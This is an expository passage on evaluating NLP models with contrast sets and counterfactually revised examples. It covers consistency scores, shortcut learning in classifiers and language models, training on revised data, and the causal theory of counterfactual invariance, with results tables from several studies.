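Consistency counts a set only if the model gets every member right, so it can't be higher than the average accuracy on those members. With two members per set, consistency can be anywhere from 2a − 1 to a, where a is the average accuracy. At 90% accuracy, for example, consistency is 80% if no pair contains more than one error and 90% if the errors always come in pairs. Larger sets are harder to pass, so consistency scores for sets of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

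The score is especially useful when a shortcut gives the same answer to both members of a pair. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, made such pairs to test misogyny detection in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In each pair, one sentence uses a slur against a woman and the other condemns calling a woman that. A classifier that flags every slur gets half the sentences right but never gets both sentences in a pair right.

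The best of five simple classifiers reached 93% accuracy and 82% consistency on these sentences. On the full test, which also includes pairs without slurs, two classifiers had similar accuracies (82.5% and 84.7%) but different consistencies (58.9% and 71.2%). A frontier language model, which Yadav and Bhardwaj included as a ceiling, got every pair right.

### Who should write the edits

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write its contrast sets. The creators know which abilities they meant to test and can list them before editing. Crowd workers would first need to learn to distinguish these abilities. Automatic editing is difficult because a program would usually need to be able to do the task already in order to change the correct answer reliably.

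Gardner and colleagues also recommend editing without checking a model's answers. If editors keep only the changes that fool one model, the test will reflect that model's weaknesses, and another model may score higher only because it has different weaknesses. They do allow editors to try a model on a few early edits to see which phenomena are worth their time.

Contrast sets differ from adversarial examples, which attackers or testers design to make a particular model fail. An adversarial edit changes the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same, which shows that the model is too sensitive to irrelevant changes. Most contrast-set edits change the correct answer, so they usually reveal when a model is not sensitive enough to relevant changes.

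### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Accuracy fell on all ten, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. Three of them show how much the results vary:

| Dataset | Task | Original | Edited | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **DROP** | Questions requiring arithmetic or sorting | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
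| **IMDb** | Positive or negative film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| **UD parsing** | Finding the word that a phrase modifies | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The scores are percentages, except the first two for DROP, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. For DROP, the editors added reasoning steps, changed words such as "shortest" to "longest", or changed the order of events. For IMDb, they rewrote reviews that crowd workers had already revised for Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton.

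A lower score on the edited examples could also mean that they are harder or contain mistakes. To check, the researchers took the tests themselves on four datasets, with different people writing and answering the examples. On IMDb, their accuracy was 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits, so difficulty can hardly explain BERT's drop of 9.6 points. But on Quoref, a test of working out who or what a passage refers to, their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4 and the model's from 70.5 to 55.4, so some of the model's loss may be due to harder questions.

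For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 examples. Writing and checking the 947 DROP examples took about 16 hours. The film reviews took longer, about 70 hours for 588. Each parsing example took 10 to 15 minutes because the editor also had to correct the grammatical annotation.

### The parser that kept its answer

In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" modifies "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". Gardner and colleagues made 150 pairs of original and edited sentences like these. Half of the edits changed the phrase's attachment from a verb to a noun, and the other half from a noun to a verb. The parser attached the phrase correctly in 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones.

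If success on an edited sentence were unrelated to success on its original, the parser would get both right in about 30% of pairs (0.647 × 0.460 = 0.298). It got both right in 17.3%. Normally the share would be above 30%, because some pairs are easier than others and a parser that gets one sentence of an easy pair right tends to get the other right too.

The percentages correspond to 97, 69 and 26 sentences or pairs out of 150, which is enough to reconstruct the whole pattern:

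| | Edit right | Edit wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Original right** | 26 pairs | 71 pairs |
| **Original wrong** | 43 pairs | 10 pairs |

In 114 of the 150 pairs (76%), the parser got exactly one sentence right. A parser that always kept the same attachment after the edit would do this in every pair, because the edit always changes the correct attachment. Gardner and colleagues similarly conclude that the parser mostly decides whether "with" goes better with "demanded" or "talks" and largely ignores the rest of the phrase.

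The reconstruction is only indirect evidence that the parser's answers stayed the same, because when the parser was wrong, it may sometimes have chosen a third word instead of the old attachment. The published scores don't show how often this happened. These sentences were also unusually difficult for the parser, which scored 79% on prepositions in general. But difficulty alone would have made it fail both sentences in many pairs, and it did so in only ten. The accuracy scores alone would not have shown this pattern, because they are compatible with any consistency from 10.7% to 46.0%.

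### Why failure is more informative than success

A model that gets a correctly labelled example wrong is following a wrong rule, but a model can also follow a wrong rule and pass, because no editor can write every sentence near a pivot. The model that relied on "before", for example, would have passed a set without the reordered sentence. Adding an example around a pivot can lower the consistency score but never raise it, so Gardner and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound on how well the model matches the correct boundary.

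Training on similar examples makes success even less informative. BERT's perfect score on HANS after extra training did not rule out a new shortcut involving passives, which showed up only when McCoy and colleagues left some templates out. For the same reason, Gardner and colleagues did not train their models on contrast sets.

A failure shows that something is wrong with the model's rule, but not necessarily what. The parsing result is unusually clear because there were two plausible attachments and the errors followed a pattern. A wrong answer on an edited DROP question could come from a shortcut, a mistake in arithmetic or a misreading of the passage.

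### Familiar problems with a changed detail

A large language model may have seen a famous problem and its solution many times in training, so the problem's familiar wording can act as a shortcut. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested this with 30 riddles and a lightly edited version of each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick.

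Without extended reasoning, nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, correctly answered 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the edited ones. People did better on the edited riddles, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the originals. Since the edits made the riddles easier for people, the models probably didn't do worse because the problems were harder. The models varied, however, and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised that the edited version had no trick.

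The experimenters also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. This supports the explanation that the models were recalling answers.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found similar failures using 149 edited versions of 25 classic puzzles. The leading models solved nearly all the originals but often repeated the memorised solution after an edit had made it wrong. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out −1 as the answer to a rewritten mathematics problem, then rejected it and gave 20, the answer to the original. Such errors were less common on newer benchmarks, which models have had less opportunity to memorise.

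In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) changed single words in 50 programming problems, for example from "max" to "min". They ran the models' programs on the tests for the original problem, so a program that passed had solved the wrong task. This happened 46% of the time when the function kept its descriptive name and about 34% when it was given a neutral one, so the name was evidently one of the cues the models used. The programs that failed may not have solved the new task either, since the experiment only used the original tests. A language model wrote the edits, up to ten in succession, without the expert control that Gardner and colleagues recommend.

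### Consistency in the newest models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the consistency of 18 recent language models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The test has 136 families of prompts, each with an original and three close variants. A variant may leave the correct answer unchanged, unlike most contrast-set edits.

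Each model answered every prompt six times. If c_j is the number of correct answers to prompt j, the family's score is the probability that four answers drawn from each prompt's six are all correct:

Π_{j=1..4} C(c_j, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from n. One wrong answer among the 24 lowers the family's score from 100% to 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four answers to that prompt exclude it.

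The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their family scores averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, 92.4%. If all 16 answers in a draw had the same independent chance of being right, the average family score would be about 60%. If answers to the same prompt always agreed and only the prompts were independent, it would be about 88%. The actual average is close to the second figure, so the failures are concentrated on particular prompts.

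The failures are much less concentrated in particular families. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, had a 93.8% chance of answering a given prompt correctly four times in a row. If its success on each of the four prompts in a family were independent, its family score would be 77.4%, and the observed score was 80.5%. A model that lacked the necessary skill would tend to fail several variants together, which would push the observed score much further above 77.4%. But different models often failed the same variant. In one family of spatial problems, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same prompt. That version is evidently hard for them, but the scores don't show why.

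The 86% is not an estimate of how often these models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in a trial group had failed. Gardner and colleagues advise against this kind of selection. Most of the 18 models came out after the prompts were written, so the test was not built around their particular mistakes, but the prompts are still harder for models than a random sample would be. The figure also does not show that people are more consistent than the models. People got 90.8% of the original prompts right on a single attempt, but nobody tested them on the variants or asked them to repeat their answers.

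About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images. In another 8%, the models answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the standard solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed.

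## Counterfactually revised examples as tests and training data

Gardner and colleagues used their contrast sets only for testing. Kaushik and colleagues had earlier paid crowd workers to revise thousands of examples, and used the revisions for both training and testing. They compared models trained on the originals, on the revisions and on both.

### Revising a text to fit another label

Workers were instructed to revise film reviews so that the opposite label became correct, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. In one review, a worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

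Two workers revised each of 2,500 reviews, taking about five minutes per revision. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2% and kept one revision for each of 2,440 reviews. The places that two workers changed in the same review overlapped by only about 26%, so there are evidently many ways to reverse a review.

The researchers also collected revisions for SNLI, a natural language inference dataset about scenes in photographs. Workers changed either the premise or the hypothesis and left the other sentence alone. They revised each sentence once for each of the two other labels, so each original pair gained four revised versions. Other workers then checked the labels.

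### Failure in both directions

The table shows accuracy on film reviews for BERT and for a Bi-LSTM, a smaller network that reads text in both directions and had no earlier training on general text.

| Training data | Bi-LSTM, originals | Bi-LSTM, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1,707 originals** | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| **1,707 revisions** | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
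| **Both** | 81.7% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| **About 3,400 originals** | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The paper gives the Bi-LSTM's 81.7% in its introduction and 81.5% in its results table. The last row shows that doubling the data without revisions helps much less on revised reviews.

The Bi-LSTM trained on the revisions did not do well on the originals, as a model should if the revisions were simply harder. A made-up example shows why. Suppose 100 original reviews contain the word "horror" and 80 of them are negative. The workers reverse the opinions but leave "horror" in place, so 80 of the 100 revisions are positive. A model trained on the originals learns to associate "horror" with negative reviews, while one trained on the revisions learns to associate it with positive reviews. In the combined data, the word appears in 100 reviews with each label, so it does not help predict the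 label.

Kaushik and colleagues found this pattern in a linear classifier. Words such as "horror" and "romantic" were among its strongest predictors when it trained on either set alone, but not when it trained on both. They also deleted the edited passages from the original reviews and trained models on what remained. The Bi-LSTM still classified 60.2% of ordinary reviews correctly, although the remaining text was compatible with either label. BERT scored 49.2%, no better than guessing. BERT's drops in the table may be smaller because it had already trained on a large body of text in which the same shortcuts did not hold.

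The Bi-LSTM did not rely on shortcuts alone. A model that used only the text left unchanged by the revision would give the same answer to both versions of a review, so its accuracies on originals and revisions would add up to 100%. The Bi-LSTM's add up to 135%, so it got both versions right for at least 35% of the reviews.

Revised text also has regularities of its own, since workers tend to insert the same words, such as "great" and "bad". When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell revised reviews from originals, it succeeded 77.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A sentiment model could therefore learn to treat "horror" as a bad sign in originals and a good sign in revisions, and score well on both without giving up the shortcut. (This is less of a worry for SNLI, where BERT could hardly distinguish the two.)

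Unrevised reviews are a better test, because a model can't improve its accuracy on them by recognising revisions. Training on both original and revised reviews, rather than on the same number of originals alone, raised the Bi-LSTM's accuracy on Amazon product reviews from 65.9% to 82.7%, and BERT's from 80.0% to 85.1%. Both models also improved on Yelp reviews and tweets.

### Hiding the premise

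In SNLI, the hypothesis alone often reveals the label. For example, "nobody is" appears only in contradictions. Kaushik and colleagues measured this shortcut by training a Bi-LSTM on hypotheses alone. Always choosing the most common label gives about 35% accuracy, so the model's accuracy above that has to come from the wording of the hypothesis.

The Bi-LSTM scored 69% after training on all of SNLI and 44% after training on a mixture of originals and revisions. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the revisions, because SNLI has about 500,000 training pairs and the mixture has only 8,300. The Bi-LSTM scored 60% after training on 8,300 original pairs, so the revisions lowered the score by about 16 points. They did so because three of the five versions of each pair share a hypothesis but have three different labels.

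This experiment isolates how much a model can learn from the hypotheses in the training data, but it doesn't show whether a model that sees both sentences still uses the shortcut. BERT's accuracy on pairs with revised premises bears on that question. It was 44.6% after training on 8,300 originals and 64.6% after training on the mixture. On ordinary pairs, its accuracy was about four points lower with the mixture.

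Gains on revised pairs do not necessarily carry over to other data. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that adding revised examples to the training data helped no more on other inference datasets than adding a similar number of ordinary examples, and made models worse on some challenge examples.

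### What an incomplete edit teaches

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute these mixed results to how varied the edits are. Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza, so the hypothesis "two children are eating" is true. An editor can make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, as "horror" did, and a model learns to ignore the number.

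They show this in a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The intended features x_r and the shortcut features x_s are both noisy signals of the label, with averages yμ_r and yμ_s. Fitting the model by least squares gives the weights

w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ μ, where μ = [μ_r, μ_s]

μ_r and μ_s enter the formula in the same way, so the shortcut also gets weight. An ideal edit flips the label and shifts the intended features from x_r to x_r − 2yμ_r, so that they are centered on the other class's average, while leaving x_s unchanged. In the combined set of originals and revisions, x_s is then uncorrelated with the label and gets zero weight.

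If the edits change only some of the intended features, the others stay the same while the label flips. The fitted model therefore gives them zero weight, just as it does shortcuts.

Whether incomplete edits are worse than none depends on q, the share of the intended signal that they cover. Suppose the noise has unit variance, and the intended features and the shortcut are equally strong (μ_r and μ_s both have length 1). Error is the average squared difference from the output of the best model that uses only intended features, on data where the shortcut is uninformative. It works out as

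no edits: 1/6

incomplete edits: 1/2 − q/(1 + q)

Complete edits (q = 1) bring the error to zero. Edits that cover a quarter of the signal give an error of 0.3, nearly twice as high as with no edits. Edits that cover half the signal (q = 1/2) give the same error as no edits. Joshi and He state a threshold of about 0.77, but the assumptions they list lead to 1/2. In either case, edits that cover too little of the signal increase the error.

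Joshi and He then sorted the SNLI revisions by type of edit. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT, on 700 originals and 700 revisions of a single type, and tested it on revisions of several types. The baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary examples.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Ordinary examples** | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
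| **Word replaced** | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| **Words inserted** | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| **Phrase replaced** | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on word replacements or insertions helped with the same type of edit and hurt with every other type shown. Training on phrase replacements did less harm, probably because that category includes many kinds of change.

The same experiment on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, gave more favourable results. Revisions with replaced words improved accuracy on all five types tested. But only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were revisions, so the model may have learned from the ordinary questions about the features that the edits missed.

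Joshi and He also found that variety mattered for models tested on MultiNLI. With the number of examples fixed at 1,400, accuracy rose as they included more types of edit. Collecting more revisions helped less, and above about 2,000 examples ordinary data worked better than revised data.

The revisions even strengthened some shortcuts. Workers often created a contradiction by adding a negation, so negation predicted "contradiction" more strongly in the revised data than in the originals. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary examples and 55.7% after training on revisions. A revision can break the link between the label and the words left unchanged, but the words the editor adds can become a new shortcut. *CORE* (2022) found a partial remedy. Editors relied less on negation and antonyms when they first saw related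 sentences retrieved from other texts.

### Edits found with the tested model

Programs can produce edits more cheaply than people can, but some have a different goal. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, search for a small edit that changes a particular model's answer. Their program blanks out the words that most affect the answer and has a language model fill the gaps, repeating this until the tested model switches to the desired label.

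In one favourable film review, the program changed only the rating, from 7/10 to 4/10. The tested model's answer then switched from "positive" to "negative", though the text still praised the acting and called the film fun. The program searches for edits that change the model's answer, whereas a human editor tries to change which answer is correct, so they usually change different words. On 76 reviews where human revisions also changed the model's answer, the program's edits covered only about 30% of the words that people had changed.

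Such edits are useful for discovering a shortcut, and ratings were among the words that the program changed most disproportionately. The edits need further checking before they are used as labelled examples. Labelling the 4/10 review "negative" would make the shortcut look correct in a test, and Ross and colleagues warn that training on such examples could reinforce it. *iFlip* (2026) also defines its edits by the model's answer. It gives a language model repeated feedback, including the tested model's confidence, because a single attempt often fails to change the label.

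### Edits written by language models

Other programs are designed to change the correct label, as human editors do. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, allowed much looser rewriting. They extracted topics such as "movie" and "plot devices" from a review, then had a language model tuned to the opposite sentiment write a new text containing them. With equal amounts of training data, one version of these texts matched human revisions on Amazon reviews (both 91.9%) but did worse on expert-written contrast sets (90.0% against 92.8%). In a sample the researchers checked, only about half of that version's texts had changed sentiment. They advised against using them as tests because a correct answer would often be marked wrong.

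Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, found the same weakness in sexism and hate speech detection. One program changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not like female managers teachers", which is just as sexist. Human revisions were the best training data overall, followed closely by ChatGPT's.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) used GPT-5 mini to edit SNLI premises so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed fixed, and kept only edits that two language-model judges approved. Training on the resulting pairs raised a small model's contrast consistency from 63.5% to 81.0%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples kept accuracy at 88.4% with the same consistency. Because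 the training and test edits came from the same process, the model may partly have learned patterns specific to GPT-5 mini's edits.

Automatic judges can also distort a test. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) compares how well language models and people check grammatical minimal pairs. On English pairs, models asked to choose the better sentence agreed with the human majority about 94–95% of the time. But they caught only 9–20% of the pairs whose intended label people did not support, while a single person caught 47%. The study's main filter, which had a language model rate each sentence separately, also rejected many good pairs. These were 18.9 points harder for the ten tested models than the pairs it accepted, so filtering removed many items that would have exposed failures. The study covers grammar, but the same risk exists wherever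 similar models write test items, check them and are tested on them.

### Editing the shortcut instead

A language model can also change a suspected shortcut in an example without changing the correct label. *UNMASK* uses such edits to find out which correlations a classifier relies on. It tested ten features that predicted labels in MultiNLI, including negation and word overlap. Removing a feature significantly lowered the probability of the associated label for nine of the ten with BERT and six with RoBERTa.

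Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use such edits to correct a model's answers without retraining it. If gender is a shortcut for occupation, an editing model writes a version of a biography for each gender, and the method averages the classifier's predictions:

f(x) = Σ_s w_s M(τ(x, s))

Here τ(x, s) is the text with the shortcut set to s, M is the classifier's predicted probability, and the weights w_s add up to 1. With fixed weights, the result doesn't depend on the gender in the original text, provided the editor changes nothing else. The best of these methods often performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on data in which the shortcut was uninformative, although the classifier still relies on the shortcut.

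Language models asked to change one feature of a text often change others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score responses and help train language models. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite a film review full of typos so that it no longer began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When they had it rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. This correction works if the side effects are the same whichever way the editor changes the feature, and if their effect on the score doesn't depend on that feature.

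## What a minimal edit shows about cause

An ordinary test shows which features and answers occur together. Changing a feature on purpose can show what that feature causes. But a feature can affect the correct label, the model's answer, both or neither. Suppose an editor changes "pizza" to "sushi" in a favourable restaurant review, and the model's answer switches from "positive" to "negative". The edit shows that the word affected the model's answer. To call the switch a mistake, someone also has to know that the review is still favourable, which testing the model cannot establish.

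A correlation in the training data doesn't show that a model uses it. In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction are about ten times as high when the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". When *UNMASK* removed this pattern without changing the correct label, neither BERT nor RoBERTa became noticeably less likely to answer "contradiction". BERT relied on three other features associated with contradiction that RoBERTa didn't use, although both had trained on the same data.

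Comparing existing texts with and without a feature can also mislead, because the texts differ in other ways. When Reber and colleagues compared the scores that reward models gave to long and short responses, length appeared to have a large effect. The effect was much smaller when they had a language model rewrite the responses to change their length and corrected for the rewriting's side effects. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may result mainly from comparing existing responses.

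Even a careful edit supports only a narrow conclusion. *UNMASK* also tested 13 words or patterns that strongly predicted the labels of film reviews, and removing them had almost no effect on BERT's answers. BERT may still rely on sentiment words, because an editor who removes "brilliant" has to leave or add something equally favourable to keep the label the same. The edit therefore tests only whether BERT depends on that particular word. If an edit removes several features together, the measured effect is an upper limit for each one.

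### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what it means for a model to ignore a feature. Let Z be a property that should not affect the answer, such as the cuisine in a restaurant review. X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z, with everything that doesn't depend on Z left as it was. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that no change in Z alters the answer of a predictor f:

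f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

An invariant sentiment classifier would give the same answer for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". A pair of edited texts tests this directly, but such pairs can be hard to make. Changing the sentiment of a whole document, for instance, is difficult to automate. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of invariance in unedited data, and found that the sign depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

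In one of their examples, a model predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the label is the cause and the model has to infer it from its effect, which is called anti-causal prediction. Z is the film's genre, and the predicted rating should not change when an editor replaces "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor.

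Suppose that fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror. An invariant predictor uses only the parts of the text that genre doesn't affect. Those parts still reflect the rating, and ratings differ between genres, so the predictor's answers will differ between genres too. Among reviews with the same rating, however, its answers should have no connection with genre. The sign is independence given the label:

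f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

In the other example, the task is to predict whether users will vote a product review helpful. They vote after reading it, so the text causes the label. Z is now the review's sentiment, and changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not affect the prediction. Sentiment and helpfulness may still be correlated because of a common cause, which statisticians call confounding. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, for example, and book buyers may be readier to click "helpful". The parts of the text that sentiment doesn't affect then have no connection with sentiment, so the sign is plain independence:

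f(X) ⊥ Z

This applies when confounding causes the correlation. If the correlation instead comes from how examples were selected for the dataset, and sentiment has no other bearing on helpfulness, the sign is again independence given the label.

An invented set of 100 film reviews shows why the difference matters:

| | Positive rating | Negative rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Comedy** | 40 reviews | 10 reviews |
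| **Horror** | 10 reviews | 40 reviews |

A perfect predictor labels every review correctly, whatever the genre, so it satisfies independence given the label. But it answers "positive" for 80% of the comedies and only 20% of the horror films, so it violates plain independence. To answer "positive" equally often for both genres, it would have to make at least 30 mistakes, for example by answering "negative" for 30 of the positive comedies.

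When the text causes the label, it can be a mistake to test whether predictions are independent of a feature, such as sentiment, among examples with the same label. Suppose there are 50 book reviews, all favourable, and 50 shoe reviews, all unfavourable, and half of each are detailed. Users vote every book review helpful, but only the detailed shoe reviews. A predictor that ignores sentiment and answers "helpful" only for detailed reviews gives that answer for half the favourable reviews and half the unfavourable ones. Among the reviews that users voted helpful, it answers "helpful" for 25 of the 50 favourable reviews and all 25 unfavourable ones. A tester who looked only at these reviews would wrongly conclude that the predictor uses sentiment.

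Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one anti-causal task, the model had to tell from a review whether the product was in the "Clothing" category, regardless of the review's sentiment. They tested it by swapping favourable and unfavourable adjectives. The penalty for dependence on sentiment within each label made the model less sensitive to these swaps, while the penalty for overall dependence made it more sensitive than ordinary training had. On MNLI, where crowd workers wrote sentences to fit a given label, only the within-label penalty improved worst-group accuracy.

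The Waterbirds benchmark also has an anti-causal structure, because its makers started from a bird of known type and then added a background. Comparing a classifier's accuracy on waterbirds over land and over water therefore tests whether its predictions are independent of the background given the label. For other datasets, the causal direction is debatable. Eisenstein points out that a writer may have had the label in mind, which makes the text its effect, or an annotator may have chosen the label after reading the text.

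### Passing the check does not prove invariance

The observable signs describe averages over many texts, while invariance is a condition on each text, so the signs can hold even when invariance fails in every case. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example in which Z is 0 or 1, U is 0 or 1 according to a fair coin toss, and the outcome is 1 when Z and U differ and 0 otherwise. The outcome is independent of Z because it is 1 half the time for either value of Z. Yet changing Z while keeping the same coin toss always reverses the outcome.

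A sentiment classifier could behave in the same way. If only the genre in a review changes, from comedy to horror, a classifier that must answer "positive" or "negative" has four possible responses: "positive" for both versions, for neither, for only the comedy, or for only the horror film. If it favours comedy in half the reviews and horror in the other half, the effects cancel out and both genres get the same share of positive answers.

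The calculation by Fawkes and Evans gives the range of possibilities. If the share of positive answers is p for both genres, the share of reviews whose answer would survive a change of genre lies between

|1 − 2p| and 1

With p = 50%, anywhere from none to all of the answers could stay the same. With p = 90%, at least 80% must stay the same, but only because the classifier gives the same answer so often. Independence conditions alone, however many a predictor satisfies, provably put no lower limit on this share. Edited pairs avoid the problem because they compare each text with its own altered version, so opposite effects can't cancel out as long as the tester counts changed answers instead of averaging them.

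Full invariance may also be more than a designer wants. Fawkes and Evans prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that Z doesn't affect. If genre affects everything in a review that a classifier could use, an invariant classifier must always give the same answer.

Veitch and colleagues describe a case in which invariance discards reliable information. Suppose a feature of the text is present only when the label and Z are both 1. Its presence then guarantees that the label is 1, however strongly the label and Z are correlated. But changing Z to 0 removes the feature, so an invariant predictor can't use it. They show that invariance gives the best worst-case performance under shifts in that correlation only if further conditions hold, including that the parts of the text Z affects carry no additional information about the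 label.

### Necessary and sufficient features

Even a perfect reader would fail the invariance test for many words in a language task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares a director's name in a film review with "not" in an inference problem. Researchers have called both features spurious, but replacing the director's name leaves the sentiment unchanged, while removing "not" often changes the correct label.

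They measure the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation. Let xᵢ be a feature, such as the presence of "not", and let y be a label. Y(…) is the correct label after the change in parentheses:

probability of necessity: PN = P(Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Y = y)

probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, Y ≠ y)

PN is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, among texts that have both. PS is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among texts that have neither. Suppose that replacing "not" changes the correct label of 90 out of 100 contradictions, and that adding "not" to 100 other pairs turns 30 of them into contradictions. Then PN is 0.9 and PS is 0.3, so "not" is usually necessary but less often sufficient. In a movie review, a director's name scores close to zero on both. Adding "the movie is brilliant" to a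 negative review is likely to make it more favourable, so that sentence has a high PS for the positive label.

Both figures are averages over contexts, and there are exceptions. In "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", the film's name matters a great deal. "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" would contradict "The woman was happy" with or without "not".

PN and PS describe the correct label, so they indicate how a good model should respond to an edit. For an irrelevant feature such as a director's name, the tester can change the feature itself, and any change in the answer is an error. The same edit is useless for detecting excessive reliance on "not". Take the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", from an example by Joshi and colleagues, and compare a model that understands the sentences with one that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds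 "not":

| Hypothesis | Correct answer | Model that understands | Model that looks for "not" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **The differential will not grow** | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| **The differential will grow** | No contradiction | No contradiction | No contradiction |
| **The differential will not shrink** | No contradiction | No contradiction | Contradiction |

Removing "not" changes both models' answers, and both new answers are correct. Only the last hypothesis distinguishes the models, because it keeps "not" and changes the label by changing another word. To tell the models apart, the tester has to edit the context and leave the suspected shortcut in place.

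That makes failure harder to interpret. A model that gets the last hypothesis wrong may rely too much on "not" or have trouble with "shrink". Joshi and colleagues found evidence of this problem in HANS, the challenge set for the word-overlap shortcut. They trained two models on MNLI and tested them on HANS and on ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise.

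| | HANS, entailment | HANS, no entailment | High-overlap MNLI, entailment | High-overlap MNLI, no entailment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **BERT-base** | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| **RoBERTa-large** | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large appears to be badly misled by overlap on HANS, where the gap between the two kinds of pair is 43.7 points, but on the MNLI pairs the gap is only 3.5 points. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to grammar that is rare in MNLI. HANS requires a model to understand passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers", and that "Probably the artists saw the authors" doesn't entail "The artists saw the authors". The edits that created the conflict between overlap and label also introduced this rare grammar.

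McCoy and colleagues had tried to prevent this by choosing verbs that MNLI uses in the same constructions. But a model can see a construction in training without learning what follows from it. The MNLI pairs aren't a clean measure of the shortcut either, because up to a fifth of the words in the hypothesis can be new, and one new word may be enough to show that the hypothesis doesn't follow. HANS may therefore overstate how much the models rely on overlap in ordinary text, and the MNLI pairs may understate it.

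Unfamiliar grammar can't be the whole explanation, because it could cause mistakes in both directions, and BERT-base nearly always erred towards "entailment". The model probably falls back on word overlap when it can't work out the answer. A tester could separate the two problems by keeping the grammar and reducing the overlap, for instance by pairing "Probably the artists saw the authors" with "The painters noticed the writers". A model that still answers "entailment" mishandles "probably", whether or not it also relies on overlap.

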